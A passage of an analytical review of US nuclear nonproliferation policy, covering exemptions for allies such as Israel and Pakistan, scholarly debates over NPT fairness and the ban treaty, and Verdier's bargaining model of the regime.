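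Hal Brands wondered how much of this restraint came from American promises and how much from the American soldiers stationed in West Germany and South Korea. The answer matters in practice because keeping an army abroad costs far more than making a promise.

### Keeping friends' bombs out of sight

In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) use declassified documents and interviews to argue that the Israeli, South African and Pakistani bombs were less exceptional cases than they look. The usual explanation is that the United States made exceptions for countries it needed, but in each case it first tried to stop the programme despite the friendship. When that failed, it negotiated limits, seeking to prevent tests, public declarations, the step from a nuclear capability to usable weapons, and transfers of nuclear material to others.

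In this argument, proliferation is a series of steps rather than a single event. A government can deny having an untested bomb, and its neighbours can pretend to believe the denial. A test puts the neighbours under pressure to respond and shows everyone that American policy has failed. The United States therefore still has something to gain from keeping a country's first bomb hidden.

Israel set the pattern in 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding without a written agreement. The political scientist Tom Sauer, relying on the historian Avner Cohen, describes the terms in Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024), a discussion of Gibbons's book. Israel would not test nuclear weapons and would keep saying that it would not be the first to introduce them into the region. The United States would overlook its nuclear weapons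 and stop pressing it to join the NPT. In practice, the word "introduce" let Israel own bombs as long as it neither tested nor announced them.

This bargain partly supports Rabinowitz and Miller's thesis. The United States asked for something, and Israel has never declared that it has nuclear weapons. But the United States gave up its main legal demand only a year after the treaty opened for signature. Julia Macdonald pointed out in Maddux and Macdonald's forum that the United States could have made sales of F-4 fighter aircraft conditional on an Israeli signature. She suspected that it would have pushed harder if Israel had been less valuable. In her view, Rabinowitz and Miller showed that the United States did more than people had assumed, but they did not disprove that it went easier on useful allies.

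A deeper difficulty with the Israeli case is that an American government that wanted only to protect Israel, and cared nothing for nonproliferation, would have asked for the same discretion. An open Israeli bomb would have made the friendship harder to defend. A review of Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* mentions both motives, saying that tests would have damaged American nonproliferation goals and could have embarrassed the administration of the day. The terms of the deal are not enough to establish which motive was stronger without evidence of what the United States was prepared to lose.

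Pakistan is more informative, because its value to the United States rose and fell while its nuclear programme kept advancing. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid over Pakistan's work on uranium enrichment. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, said the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration resumed large-scale aid and reached an informal deal with Pakistan that followed the Israeli precedent. American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device if aid was to continue. In 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to do so, and most aid stopped.

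American pressure was therefore weakest in the decade when Pakistan got its bomb, which counts against the idea that the United States applied inhibition to friends and rivals alike. It doesn't show that the aim was insincere, since "for the time being" turned out to be roughly accurate. The United States kept the aim but ranked it below fighting the Soviet Union, and by the time it became the top priority again, Pakistan already had the bomb.

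The leniency may have begun before the invasion. Sauer cites Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, who recalled that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in the mid-1970s not to extradite Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had stolen enrichment secrets from a company there. This is one politician's recollection, and the CIA may have had other reasons for leaving Khan free, such as wanting to see whom he dealt with.

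The limits on Pakistan had mixed results. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, and then only after India had. But Khan, known as the father of the Pakistani bomb, later supplied nuclear technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. This was probably the most harmful of the outcomes the United States had hoped to prevent after failing to stop the bomb itself.

South Africa was the most successful case. It abandoned the planned test that the superpowers discovered in 1977, and it kept its arsenal secret until it had dismantled the weapons. Brands thought American pressure helped keep the programme hidden. The South African government, already isolated over apartheid, also had its own reasons to avoid a scandal.

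In a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Jayita Sarkar observed that the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear a chain of further nuclear states, while Israel's hidden capability never did. Rabinowitz and Miller would expect this, since a hidden bomb should cause less alarm. But Sarkar added that the British and French tests, which were entirely public, had not caused such fears either. She asked whether the difference lay partly between North and South, which would mean that American officials were reacting to who had the bomb as well as to whether it was visible.

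### When other aims came first

Nuti accepted Gavin's finding that the United States had systematically tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or to limit its effects. He objected to the emphasis on continuity because he found the exceptions more interesting and harder to explain. Carter was reluctant to compromise with states seeking the bomb, whereas Nixon and Reagan were more willing to bargain. Rabinowitz's book had described these differences, but Nuti thought that her later article with Miller understated them. In all three countries, he concluded, "the overall strategic priority clearly trumped the non-proliferation one".

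In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration tried to stop the European Atomic Energy Community from building its own plant that could have given it weapons material. After the crises of 1956 and 1957 nearly broke NATO apart, the administration began sharing nuclear weapons with NATO members. Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, suggested that the United States should encourage its European allies to arm themselves to keep up the pressure on the Soviet Union, but American officials thought this too risky.

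Jeffrey Taliaferro went further than Nuti. His study, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies*, covers American policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan under every administration from Kennedy to the first Bush. He concluded that these administrations ultimately sought to contain Soviet influence. In his view, stopping allies from acquiring nuclear weapons was one way to do this, and American officials abandoned it when it interfered with containment.

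The end of the Cold War offers a test of these views. If nonproliferation had only ever served containment, American interest in it should have faded after 1991. According to Nuti, it instead moved to the centre of American policy because nothing more urgent competed with it. It slipped again after the attacks of September 2001, when the George W. Bush administration had new priorities and made its nuclear deal with India. This record is consistent with a real and lasting aim that American governments pursued when other priorities allowed. Gavin was right that the aim was independent of containment. American officials wanted to restrain "friend and foe alike", but they were much less willing to give up other goals to do so.

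Macdonald questioned what Gavin's list of inhibition policies would exclude, since it includes civilian nuclear aid, putting American nuclear weapons on allied soil, and even plans for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. If giving an ally nuclear technology and refusing it both count as inhibition, almost no American decision could count against the theory.

American help with Britain's Polaris missiles illustrates Macdonald's worry. Arming an ally with submarine-launched nuclear missiles looks like the opposite of inhibition. A defender of the theory could reply that the help made Britain's force partly dependent on the United States, and that Gavin said the United States opposed independent forces. The reply may be correct, but it needs documents showing that American officials had this purpose at the time. Macdonald thought that Gavin and the others had done such work well so far, but she expected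 it to become harder as the list grew longer.

Elisabeth Roehrlich noticed that officials had political reasons to exaggerate their consistency. When the Johnson administration decided to seek a nonproliferation treaty, it claimed in background papers that every American government since the Second World War had worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but left out Atoms for Peace. She saw a similar tendency in the scholarly debates of 2015, when the Iran agreement needed defending and Rabinowitz and Miller published an article calling the agreement a logical extension of American policy.

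### How governments came to sign

Gibbons studied when and how states join nonproliferation agreements, which is easier to observe than secret deals about bombs. In Craig and colleagues' roundtable, she summarized her conclusion that the United States was the most important single actor in creating, promoting and adapting the regime. For such treaties to spread, someone has to write the first draft, pay for the conferences, and keep asking governments that have more urgent business.

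The central idea in her book is embeddedness, which means how closely a state's preferences and values match those of the United States and the international order it leads. She sorted states into highly, moderately and weakly embedded ones, with antagonistic states at the far end. The level determines how much effort the United States must make to get a signature. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, gives examples of the four tools:

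- low-cost diplomacy, such as messages from American embassies;
- high-cost diplomacy, such as a personal request from the president to another leader;
- positive inducements, such as help with civilian nuclear energy;
- coercion, such as a threat to withhold aid.

Highly embedded states should need only the first of these. Moderately and weakly embedded states should need more, and antagonistic states will face coercion, which often fails.

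Gibbons tested this on eleven decisions by five countries about whether to join the NPT, agree in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, or accept the Additional Protocol on inspections. Sauer counted seven American successes, three failures and one case that he disputed.

| Agreement | United States succeeded | United States failed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | Japan, Indonesia, Egypt | | Cuba |
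| Extending the NPT (1995) | Japan, South Africa | Indonesia, Egypt | |
| Additional Protocol | Japan, Indonesia | Egypt | |

During the 1995 campaign to extend the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the American negotiator Thomas Graham travelled from capital to capital to get governments to commit to a position, because their ambassadors at the United Nations usually had a good deal of freedom in how they voted. American officials also worked to divide the non-aligned countries, which had stayed out of both Cold War blocs. Indonesia wanted the United States to accept a ban on nuclear tests in return for the extension, and the Americans persuaded South Africa not to back this demand. They never won over Indonesia or Egypt, but the treaty was extended anyway. Gibbons concluded that the states without nuclear weapons got no legally binding commitment in exchange.

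Cuba stayed out of the NPT for more than thirty years, and in the 1960s the Soviet foreign minister disclaimed any responsibility for its decision. In May 2002 the American official John Bolton accused Cuba of developing biological weapons, while the United States was moving towards war with Iraq over similar accusations. In September Cuba announced that it would join the treaty. Gibbons attributed this to fear of an attack. Sauer objected that there was no clear evidence for this and that Cuba was also exploring nuclear energy at the time. Gibbons replied that governments almost never admit in writing to giving in to an enemy, and that Cuba had waived an exemption from inspections and later held civil defence drills. The timing supports her explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, and North Korea left the treaty under a comparable American threat.

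Nicholas Miller, Rabinowitz's co-author on the study of hidden bombs, doubted Gibbons's claim that coercion is rare. He saw it throughout her evidence, even against close friends. The United States and Canada had hinted to Japan that it could lose its supplies of nuclear technology if it did not ratify the NPT, and Egypt and South Africa also faced threats. A president's personal request may also carry an unspoken threat. Gibbons largely conceded the point and suggested that the real difference might be between public coercion, which the United States keeps for adversaries, and private coercion, which it also uses on friends.

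This concession bears on the dispute about favouritism, because if the United States threatens its friends in private and its enemies in public, outsiders will overestimate its favouritism. Sukin's example of South Korea also suggests that there is less favouritism than it appears, since the United States made serious threats against a close ally.

The definition of embeddedness is another weakness. States that share American preferences would probably want fewer nuclear powers anyway, so they might join the NPT early whether or not Washington asked. Stronger evidence that American effort matters would come from the same country reacting differently as that effort changed. Gibbons offers something close to this for Japan. Nixon and Henry Kissinger took little interest in the NPT, and she found evidence that Japan might have joined sooner if they had pressed it directly. Japan's embeddedness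 hardly changed in those years, so the delay is some evidence that effort mattered. Sukin pointed out that Israel creates the reverse problem for Gibbons, because it is deeply embedded and has never joined.

Some reviewers thought that Gibbons gave the United States too much credit. Michal Onderco, who has written a history of the 1995 extension, stressed the help that European governments gave. He also noted that her documents come mostly from American archives, which naturally record what American officials did. Sauer doubted that nonproliferation was ever a high priority. In 1998 the American arms control agency had a budget of $35 million, against $7.5 billion for strategic nuclear forces, though the comparison is a little unfair because diplomacy needs much less money than submarines. The Clinton administration closed the agency a year later.

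The hegemon Gibbons describes is also less generous than the one in older theories, which bears the cost of order for everyone's benefit. As the political theorist S. M. Amadae pointed out in her review, the United States paid for the regime, but the regime also preserved its military advantage, since a smaller state with the bomb could keep American forces away.

### What an exemption costs the United States

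These writers all think the United States loses something when it lets a friend have the bomb, but they differ on what it loses.

Gavin argues that the spread of nuclear weapons mainly reduces American freedom of action. The United States becomes a little less able to control events and a little more likely to be pulled into a nuclear war. Secrecy does little to reduce these risks, because a hidden bomb can lead to war as well as a declared one can. The effect varies by country. Israeli weapons hardly restrict American forces, whereas West German ones could have set off a war between the superpowers. Gavin's theory therefore leaves room for some exemptions, although he did not put it that way.

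Rabinowitz and Miller put more weight on what other countries learn from an exemption, which damages the credibility of American policy and may lead others to seek the bomb too. Because this damage depends on publicity, the United States can reduce it by insisting on silence, but it can't eliminate it, since everyone who follows the subject knows that Israel has nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* argues that treating such arsenals as a situation to be "managed" weakens the rule for everyone. It also reports that officials in the George W. Bush administration saw little connection between those arsenals and the danger from hostile regimes.

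In Gibbons's theory, selective enforcement does its harm in later negotiations. She writes that the regime weakens when the United States does not give it priority, citing Nixon's indifference and Reagan's tolerance of the Pakistani programme. Miller replied that this is nearly true by definition. He distinguished lax American policy in certain cases from a weaker regime, and asked whether other countries had behaved differently as a result. Gibbons answered that Japan and Indonesia might have ratified the NPT earlier under a more committed president. That is plausible, but it concerns general neglect of the treaty and doesn't show that any country held back because of what Nixon had conceded to Israel.

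Egypt accounts for two of the three failures in Gibbons's cases. Egyptian governments have long tied their refusal of the Additional Protocol to Israel's position outside the NPT. They have also demanded a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which would require Israel to disarm. The United States got the NPT extended in 1995 without satisfying them, and the demand came up again at the treaty's 2010 review conference. The exemption for Israel has therefore done lasting, though so far modest, damage, because Egypt keeps the treaty but won't accept stricter inspections.

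Some American strategists now doubt that exemptions do any harm. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, describe two groups. Restrainers want the United States to give up many of its commitments abroad, and prioritisers want it to concentrate on China. Both are fairly open to letting some friends acquire the bomb, since a friend that can defend itself needs less American protection. Even some senior officials have signalled that they could accept a South Korean bomb. Meanwhile, the United States has had to offer more to keep South Korea non-nuclear. In 2023 it agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters and to send strategic forces to the area more visibly, in return for a renewed promise not to build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues described this as having to "pay more" for the same result.

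If the United States approved a South Korean or Japanese bomb, it would seriously undermine Gavin's claim that inhibition is a permanent part of American strategy. Montgomery and Yoshihara think approval would be a mistake even on the strategists' own terms, because the strategists overlook the period before the new arsenal is ready. While Japan was trying to build nuclear weapons, it would be a bigger target for China and its other rivals and would not yet have the means to deter them. To keep the attempt from ending in war, the United States would have to help Japan build its weapons quickly and safely. It would then have to keep supporting Japan against both nuclear and conventional threats, which is the burden the exemption was supposed to remove.

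## The case that unequal treatment undermines the order

Most writers on American policy assess how an exemption harms the United States, while critics of the nonproliferation regime ask what countries got in return for renouncing the bomb. These critics argue that the great powers promised to give up an advantage and then used the regime to keep it. They expect the rule against proliferation to become harder to uphold as other governments lose faith in that promise.

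### Equal in waiting

In February 1966 Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told senators he was surprised that the states without nuclear weapons cared less in the treaty negotiations about security guarantees than about seeing the nuclear powers begin to disarm. Kjølv Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, a history of disarmament diplomacy, attributed this to their wish to be recognized as equals. Signing the NPT meant accepting a lower legal rank, which was hard to reconcile with the principle that all sovereign states are equal. The disarmament promise in Article VI let these governments describe themselves as "equal in waiting" rather than simply inferior. The treaty's original twenty-five-year term also suggested that the inequality would be temporary.

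The governments' officials admitted in private that they didn't expect Article VI to bring about disarmament, and Mohamed Shaker, who represented Egypt in the talks, called disarmament more a question of principle than of security. Some historians doubt that there was a bargain to betray. Roland Popp considers the bargain a later idealisation of a treaty that the superpowers pushed through for Cold War reasons. Egeland largely accepted this account of the superpowers' motives but pointed out that they deliberately worded the treaty so that others could read it as a bargain. President Johnson described the treaty in similar terms at the signing ceremony.

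Discontent with the nuclear powers led to crises in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s. In the first two, the dissatisfied states won new committees, conferences and promises, and the quarrel died down. But according to Egeland, multilateral negotiations have never directly led to the dismantling of a single warhead. He found it ironic that the protests helped to stabilise the hierarchy by giving weaker states a respectable way to resist it. If he is right, decades of complaint about the NPT may have helped it last.

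### The nonproliferation complex

Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, criticised the experts. The "complex" of the title consists of dozens of government agencies, international bodies, think tanks, campaign groups and university programmes that work against the spread of nuclear weapons. It includes the IAEA, the Arms Control Association and research centres at Harvard and elsewhere. Western governments and large foundations such as Ford and MacArthur fund much of it.

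These organisations originally aimed both to stop the spread of the bomb and to abolish it. Craig and Ruzicka argued that they gave up on abolition because the great powers would not accept it. Some experts, such as John Simpson at the University of Southampton, favoured small practical steps and regarded disarmament as an unattainable ideal that hindered progress. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had run nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the inequality itself. He thought it morally acceptable as long as the nuclear powers kept their weapons only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, respected other states' independence, and worked to rely less on nuclear weapons. He believed that either sharing the bomb more equally or abolishing it would make nuclear war more likely.

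By the 1995 conference on extending the NPT, the Cold War was over and, in Craig and Ruzicka's view, the nuclear powers had lost their best excuse for not disarming. The other members could have refused to renew the treaty without real disarmament, or renewed it for a limited period, but they made it permanent, as leading experts had urged. Craig and Ruzicka blamed the self-interest of organisations in the nonproliferation complex, since without the treaty these organisations would have lost their purpose and probably their funding.

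The accusation about money is an inference from who benefited, and the critics produced little direct evidence of motive. An expert who sincerely believed that letting the treaty lapse would lead to more nuclear states had good reason to support extension. Governments also made the decision, under heavy American pressure. But much of the criticism still stands without the accusation, since even Gibbons, who is far more sympathetic to American leadership, thought that the states without nuclear weapons got nothing binding in return.

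Craig and Ruzicka thought this arrangement did three kinds of harm. One is that it gives great powers a permanent justification for war, because the NPT allows civilian nuclear programmes and almost any such programme can look suspicious. Their main example was Iraq. They conceded that the invasion had other motives, since the response was far milder when North Korea got the bomb. But they thought the experts had spent years calling for firmness and so had little to say when a government acted on their advice. Craig and Ruzicka wrote that another such war was "bound to occur" as long as nonproliferation was treated as an indisputable good. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, so the prediction was right, but both governments had quarrelled with Iran over much else for decades, and it's hard to say how much the experts contributed.

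The arrangement also breeds cynicism. Not long after President Barack Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, he agreed to spend $85 billion on modernising the American arsenal. Countries such as Japan and Germany can put up with this while they feel safe. Craig and Ruzicka worried about a later period in which American dominance fades and appeals to the moral rule against the bomb no longer persuade anyone.

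Their last complaint was that the complex crowds out bolder ideas. One is Kenneth Waltz's proposal to let nuclear weapons spread slowly and rely on deterrence, which they rejected because they thought deterrence would eventually fail. They thought gradual disarmament would fail too. A country can hide a few missiles in a submarine, and once only two or three nuclear powers remained, each would fear that another would cheat and become the only one. They concluded that only a world government could end the danger.

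This conclusion weakens their charge of hypocrisy. If no state can safely disarm without a world government, the nuclear powers were wrong to make the promise, but it is harder to blame them for failing to keep it. Egeland thought this too pessimistic. In 2017, 184 of the 193 members of the United Nations had no nuclear weapons, and many faced worse threats than Britain or France. He thought some states kept their arsenals for prestige, and quoted Boris Johnson, later Britain's prime minister, who wrote in 2015 that without nuclear weapons the country would become "a kind of military capon".

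### Apartheid, pirates and emperors

The best-known form of the complaint came from India, which wanted the bomb. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. The comparison to apartheid has some force, since the treaty's 1967 cut-off permanently determines which countries count as nuclear-weapon states. It is weaker on consent, because governments could refuse to sign the treaty, as India did, whereas black South Africans had no choice about apartheid.

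In a 2001 article, the political scientist Shampa Biswas said she thought India's charge of "nuclear apartheid" pointed to a real racial element in judgements about who could be trusted with the bomb. But she thought it also helped India's Hindu nationalist government justify its own weapons and draw attention away from exclusion at home. Although the word "apartheid" suggests a system that ought to end, a government can use it to demand a place among the privileged states. Nuclear suppliers gave India part of what it wanted in their 2008 waiver.

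In *The American Problem*, the physicist Zia Mian (2003) applied the complaint to enforcement. He retold an old story in which a captured pirate tells Alexander the Great that he is called a thief only because he has one small ship, while Alexander has a navy and is called an emperor. Mian concluded that American policy towards Israel, Iraq, North Korea, India and Pakistan followed American interests in each country and its region rather than the seriousness of the breach. He therefore called it an "American standard" instead of a double standard. He cited the historian E. P. Thompson's point that an obviously partial law cannot make anyone's power look legitimate, and added that such a law will need unending enforcement, perhaps of growing severity.

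### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole case in one place, but together they supply the following argument:

1. States without nuclear weapons accepted a lower status because they understood it to be temporary.
2. The nuclear powers made it permanent.
3. The great powers also excused their friends, which showed that the rule is a tool of their power.
4. Other governments therefore become less willing to obey the rule and help uphold it.
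5. The great powers must then rely more on coercion.

The first two steps are claims about history. Egeland's evidence supports the first fairly well, at least as a description of how governments justified signing. The second is largely true but omits how much the two largest nuclear powers have disarmed, mostly by agreement with each other. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. But none of the five has given up its arsenal, and the trend is now away from disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to the president of the UN General Assembly, quoted in allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026).

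The third step mixes a fact with an interpretation. The exemptions for Israel and India are real, but a rule that serves a great power can also serve others. Nye wrote that national policy succeeds when a country can "elevate its interest to the level of a general principle". Craig and Ruzicka quoted this as an admission, but Japan, which does not want more nuclear-armed neighbours, might see it as a fair description of a useful rule.

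The conclusion depends on the last two steps, which are predictions about cause and effect. One can test whether consent has fallen by looking at what governments do, including whether a tolerated violation leads others to break the rule. The claim about coercion is harder to test because coercion can increase for other reasons. Force became more common after 1991, but the Soviet Union's collapse had also removed the main obstacle to American military action. Iraq and Iran had dangerous enemies and would have had reasons to want the bomb even if the nuclear powers had kept every promise in Article VI, so their cases do not show that coercion grew because consent had fallen.

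### The ban treaty

Discontent with the nuclear powers has produced a separate treaty. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks the treaty. The treaty forbids every member to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no separate class for states that already have them. Egeland called it a "legal negation" of the nuclear hierarchy. The negotiators worked by majority vote, so no state had a veto. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away from the negotiations.

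The treaty came into force in January 2021. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, for a total of 101. Growth has slowed, with the total rising by only two since September 2025, when the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) put it at 99. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Support is strong even in Asia, where many of the nuclear powers are. The Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as parties, signatories or other supporters, though Japan, South Korea and the region's five nuclear-armed states oppose the treaty.

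Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hoped to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical and biological ones, so that possessing them would bring shame instead of prestige. They did not expect to disarm anyone directly. The parties ended their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but left its long-term funding unsettled, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

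Opponents think the nuclear ban treaty could weaken the NPT by dividing its members. In a 2022 joint statement, Presidents Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron called it "at odds with the existing nonproliferation and disarmament architecture", as *On Theories of Change* (2026) recounts. Egeland replied that confrontation can work better than compromise. In 1985 the non-aligned states accepted a diluted text on banning nuclear tests, and nothing came of it. In 1990 they refused to compromise, negotiations on a test ban followed, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996. The example is suggestive, but the Cold War ended in those same years, which probably did more to make a test ban possible.

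Although the ban treaty is good evidence of resentment, it is poor evidence that consent to nonproliferation is falling. Its members have stayed in the NPT, so they have now renounced nuclear weapons in two treaties. The ban also requires those without nuclear weapons to keep their existing safeguards in force. Governments that had stopped believing in nonproliferation would be more likely to keep their options open. In *Kill the NPT Collapse Thesis*, written for the European Leadership Network, Egeland himself rejected the idea that the NPT is about to collapse, unlike critics who expect its hypocrisy to destroy it.

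### Why states might keep an unfair rule

Most governments have their own reasons to do without nuclear weapons. A bomb is expensive, it alarms the neighbours, and a country with a strong ally may not need one. In the 1960s, some forecasters thought 20 to 25 states might soon have the bomb, yet the number of nuclear-armed states has hardly changed in decades. Scheinman (2021) listed several explanations for this from the research on proliferation, including a widely shared norm, the rules that support it, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. Only some of these depend on whether the regime seems fair.

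Craig and Ruzicka accepted part of this. They thought that secure countries would go along with the regime despite its hypocrisy, and that the damage would come when they no longer felt secure. Their theory is hard to refute because decades of restraint are compatible with it. A future wave of nuclear weapons programmes would not prove it right either, since frightened countries might seek the bomb even if the nuclear powers had behaved impeccably.

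Sweden shows that security concerns can override a long commitment to equality. It was a leading advocate of disarmament during the Cold War, and Egeland thought the prestige of that role helped it give up its own weapons programme. But Sweden never joined the ban treaty, and in 2024 it joined NATO. Its prime minister then said it might allow nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime. In *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, a review of Egeland's later book, Naomi Egel (2025) asked why Sweden would change course if the desire for recognition drives disarmament diplomacy. The nuclear powers had not satisfied that desire or made enough progress on disarmament to account for the change, and Sweden's fear of Russia seems a better explanation.

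### Whether disarmament would bring more restraint

If the nuclear powers weaken the regime by breaking their promises to disarm, keeping those promises should strengthen it. Scholars call this the linkage between disarmament and nonproliferation, and it matters because the nuclear powers could act on it. The issue has long divided American politicians. At a congressional hearing during Obama's presidency, published as *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, the chairman said nonproliferation was about "others having nuclear weapons" and disarmament was about "us giving up the weapons that we have".

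In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), Jeffrey Knopf grouped the arguments about a link between disarmament and nonproliferation under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. A government might support stricter inspections because it feels obliged to return a favour, for example, or because visible disarmament helps it win over opponents at home. Knopf cautiously concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation. But many other things also affect a government's choices, so disarmament alone would not make the regime effective.

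Matthew Kroenig (2016) disagreed, arguing in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* that security, economic and political factors drive other states' decisions, and that American nuclear policy explains little or nothing after accounting for them. This finding counts against the simplest form of linkage, in which each cut in the American arsenal brings a little more cooperation, but it has less bearing on the critics' case. There is only one American arsenal to study, and its largest reductions came around the end of the Cold War, when much else was changing too. A country that resents its lower status might also see little difference between an American arsenal of 10,000 warheads and one of 4,000, because the hierarchy remains either way.

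Christopher Ford, who represented the United States in nonproliferation diplomacy under George W. Bush, argued that Article VI does not require states to finish the negotiations it calls for, or to put nuclear disarmament ahead of a treaty abolishing all armies. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in 1996, advising that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as pursue them. Ford also doubted that disarming would make other governments more cooperative. The United States and Russia had made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals since the Cold War, and he saw little sign that others had become more helpful in return.

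Some critics of linkage expect disarmament to backfire. South Korea and Japan rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so deep American cuts might persuade them to build their own. The disarmament promised in Article VI in return for other states' restraint could then weaken that restraint. Critics of hierarchy would answer that this dependence is part of the unequal order, but their answer doesn't remove the risk that either country would build a bomb.

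Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. Building nuclear weapons is a rare and dangerous step, and there is little evidence that anger over Article VI has caused any government to take it. Agreeing to tougher inspections or sanctions is a much smaller decision, and grievances seem to influence it. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress towards disarming, and Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol, though it may also want to protect its enrichment technology secrets. Egypt also refuses the protocol and ties its refusal to Israel. Both countries have nonetheless stayed in the treaty without nuclear weapons.

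## How universal rules, supplier clubs and tailored deals fit together

The United States has worked much harder to keep South Korea from building nuclear weapons than to restrain Senegal, and it eventually stopped trying to disarm India. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Verdier argued that such differences are due more to how much each state would lose by giving up the bomb than to the favouritism that critics of the nonproliferation regime see in them. Some states would lose almost nothing and others a great deal, so offering them all the same terms would either waste money or leave many of them out. His model is a strong argument that unequal treatment helps keep the order stable, although it does not easily explain holdouts that nobody punished.

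### What a state gives up

Verdier assumed that states want nuclear weapons mainly because of a neighbour. Brazil, for instance, worried more about an Argentine bomb than a North Korean one. He therefore divided the world into pairs of rivals, each in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the superpowers.

The great powers that founded the regime can change this calculation by offering a reward for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty for staying out. In the model, a state joins if *a* is at least *z* − *c* − *d*, where:

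- *a* is the reward for joining;
- *z* is what the state loses if it disarms and its rival does not;
- *c* is the cost of building the bomb;
- *d* is the penalty for staying out.

States demand a larger reward for joining if they have a bitter rival, and a smaller one if they would struggle to afford a bomb. The founders can offer every state a smaller reward if the penalty for staying out is heavier.

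A state might also take the reward and build a bomb in secret, so the founders threaten to punish cheats. The threat must be harsher for states that want the bomb more. Suppose that *c* is 3, *d* is 2 and inspectors catch half of all cheats. A state with a *z* of 7 will stay honest if the threatened punishment is 6, but a state with a *z* of 14 must face a punishment of 13. Verdier concluded that bringing reluctant states into the treaty without better enforcement invites cheating. He noted that Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, all treaty members, began to cheat between 1977 and 1991, when inspections were weak.

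### The price of a uniform offer

A small example, much simpler than Verdier's own mathematics, shows why making every state the same offer uses a lot of resources. State A will join for a reward of 2 units and state B for 3. State C has a more dangerous neighbour and wants 9. Each agreement also takes the founders 2 units to negotiate, however many states sign it.

| Approach | Rewards | Negotiation | Total |
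|---|---|---|---|
| One offer to all three states | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| A separate deal with each state | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| A treaty paying 3 to each, plus a private deal paying C another 6 | 15 | 4 | 19 |

The uniform offer has to satisfy C, so the founders give A and B far more than they asked for. Verdier called this excess the "agent surplus". Separate deals avoid it but require three negotiations. The founders do best with a modest treaty for everyone and an extra deal for C. The treaty saves little negotiation with only three states, but it would save much more with a hundred states like A.

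The founders may also do better by leaving some states out. If each state's restraint is worth 12 to them, including C is just worthwhile, because it adds 11 to what they must provide. If C wanted 15 instead of 9, including it would add 17, so the founders would exclude C and punish it for staying out.

Verdier sorted real countries roughly this way. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours and ratified the NPT quickly, partly to get fuel for research reactors. Sweden could have built a bomb, but its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden did not want to and that its decision would depend on West Germany, so a treaty that restrained West Germany was enough for Sweden.

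South Korea needed a tailored deal, meaning a bilateral bargain based on rewards or threats. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea gave up the plant after the United States threatened to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor South Korea was building and promised to keep American troops in the country.

India would join the treaty only if the five recognised nuclear powers disarmed. Verdier thought they would refuse, and that disarming would have weakened the regime elsewhere, because allies that lost American nuclear protection might have wanted bombs of their own. If he was right, treating India more equally could have led to more nuclear states. His evidence was that nuclear programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran accelerated when Soviet security promises lost credibility in the late 1980s. This explanation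 fits North Korea fairly well, but Iran had no Soviet guarantee to lose.

### Which states joined sooner

Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. His statistical method estimates how quickly the remaining non-members join and how that rate varies with their circumstances. The results below come from a version covering 157 countries, 151 of which ratified.

| Circumstance | Effect on the rate of joining |
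|---|---|
| A long-running rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| A defence guarantee from a superpower | 71% higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | 57% lower |
| Income per person well above average | 35% lower |
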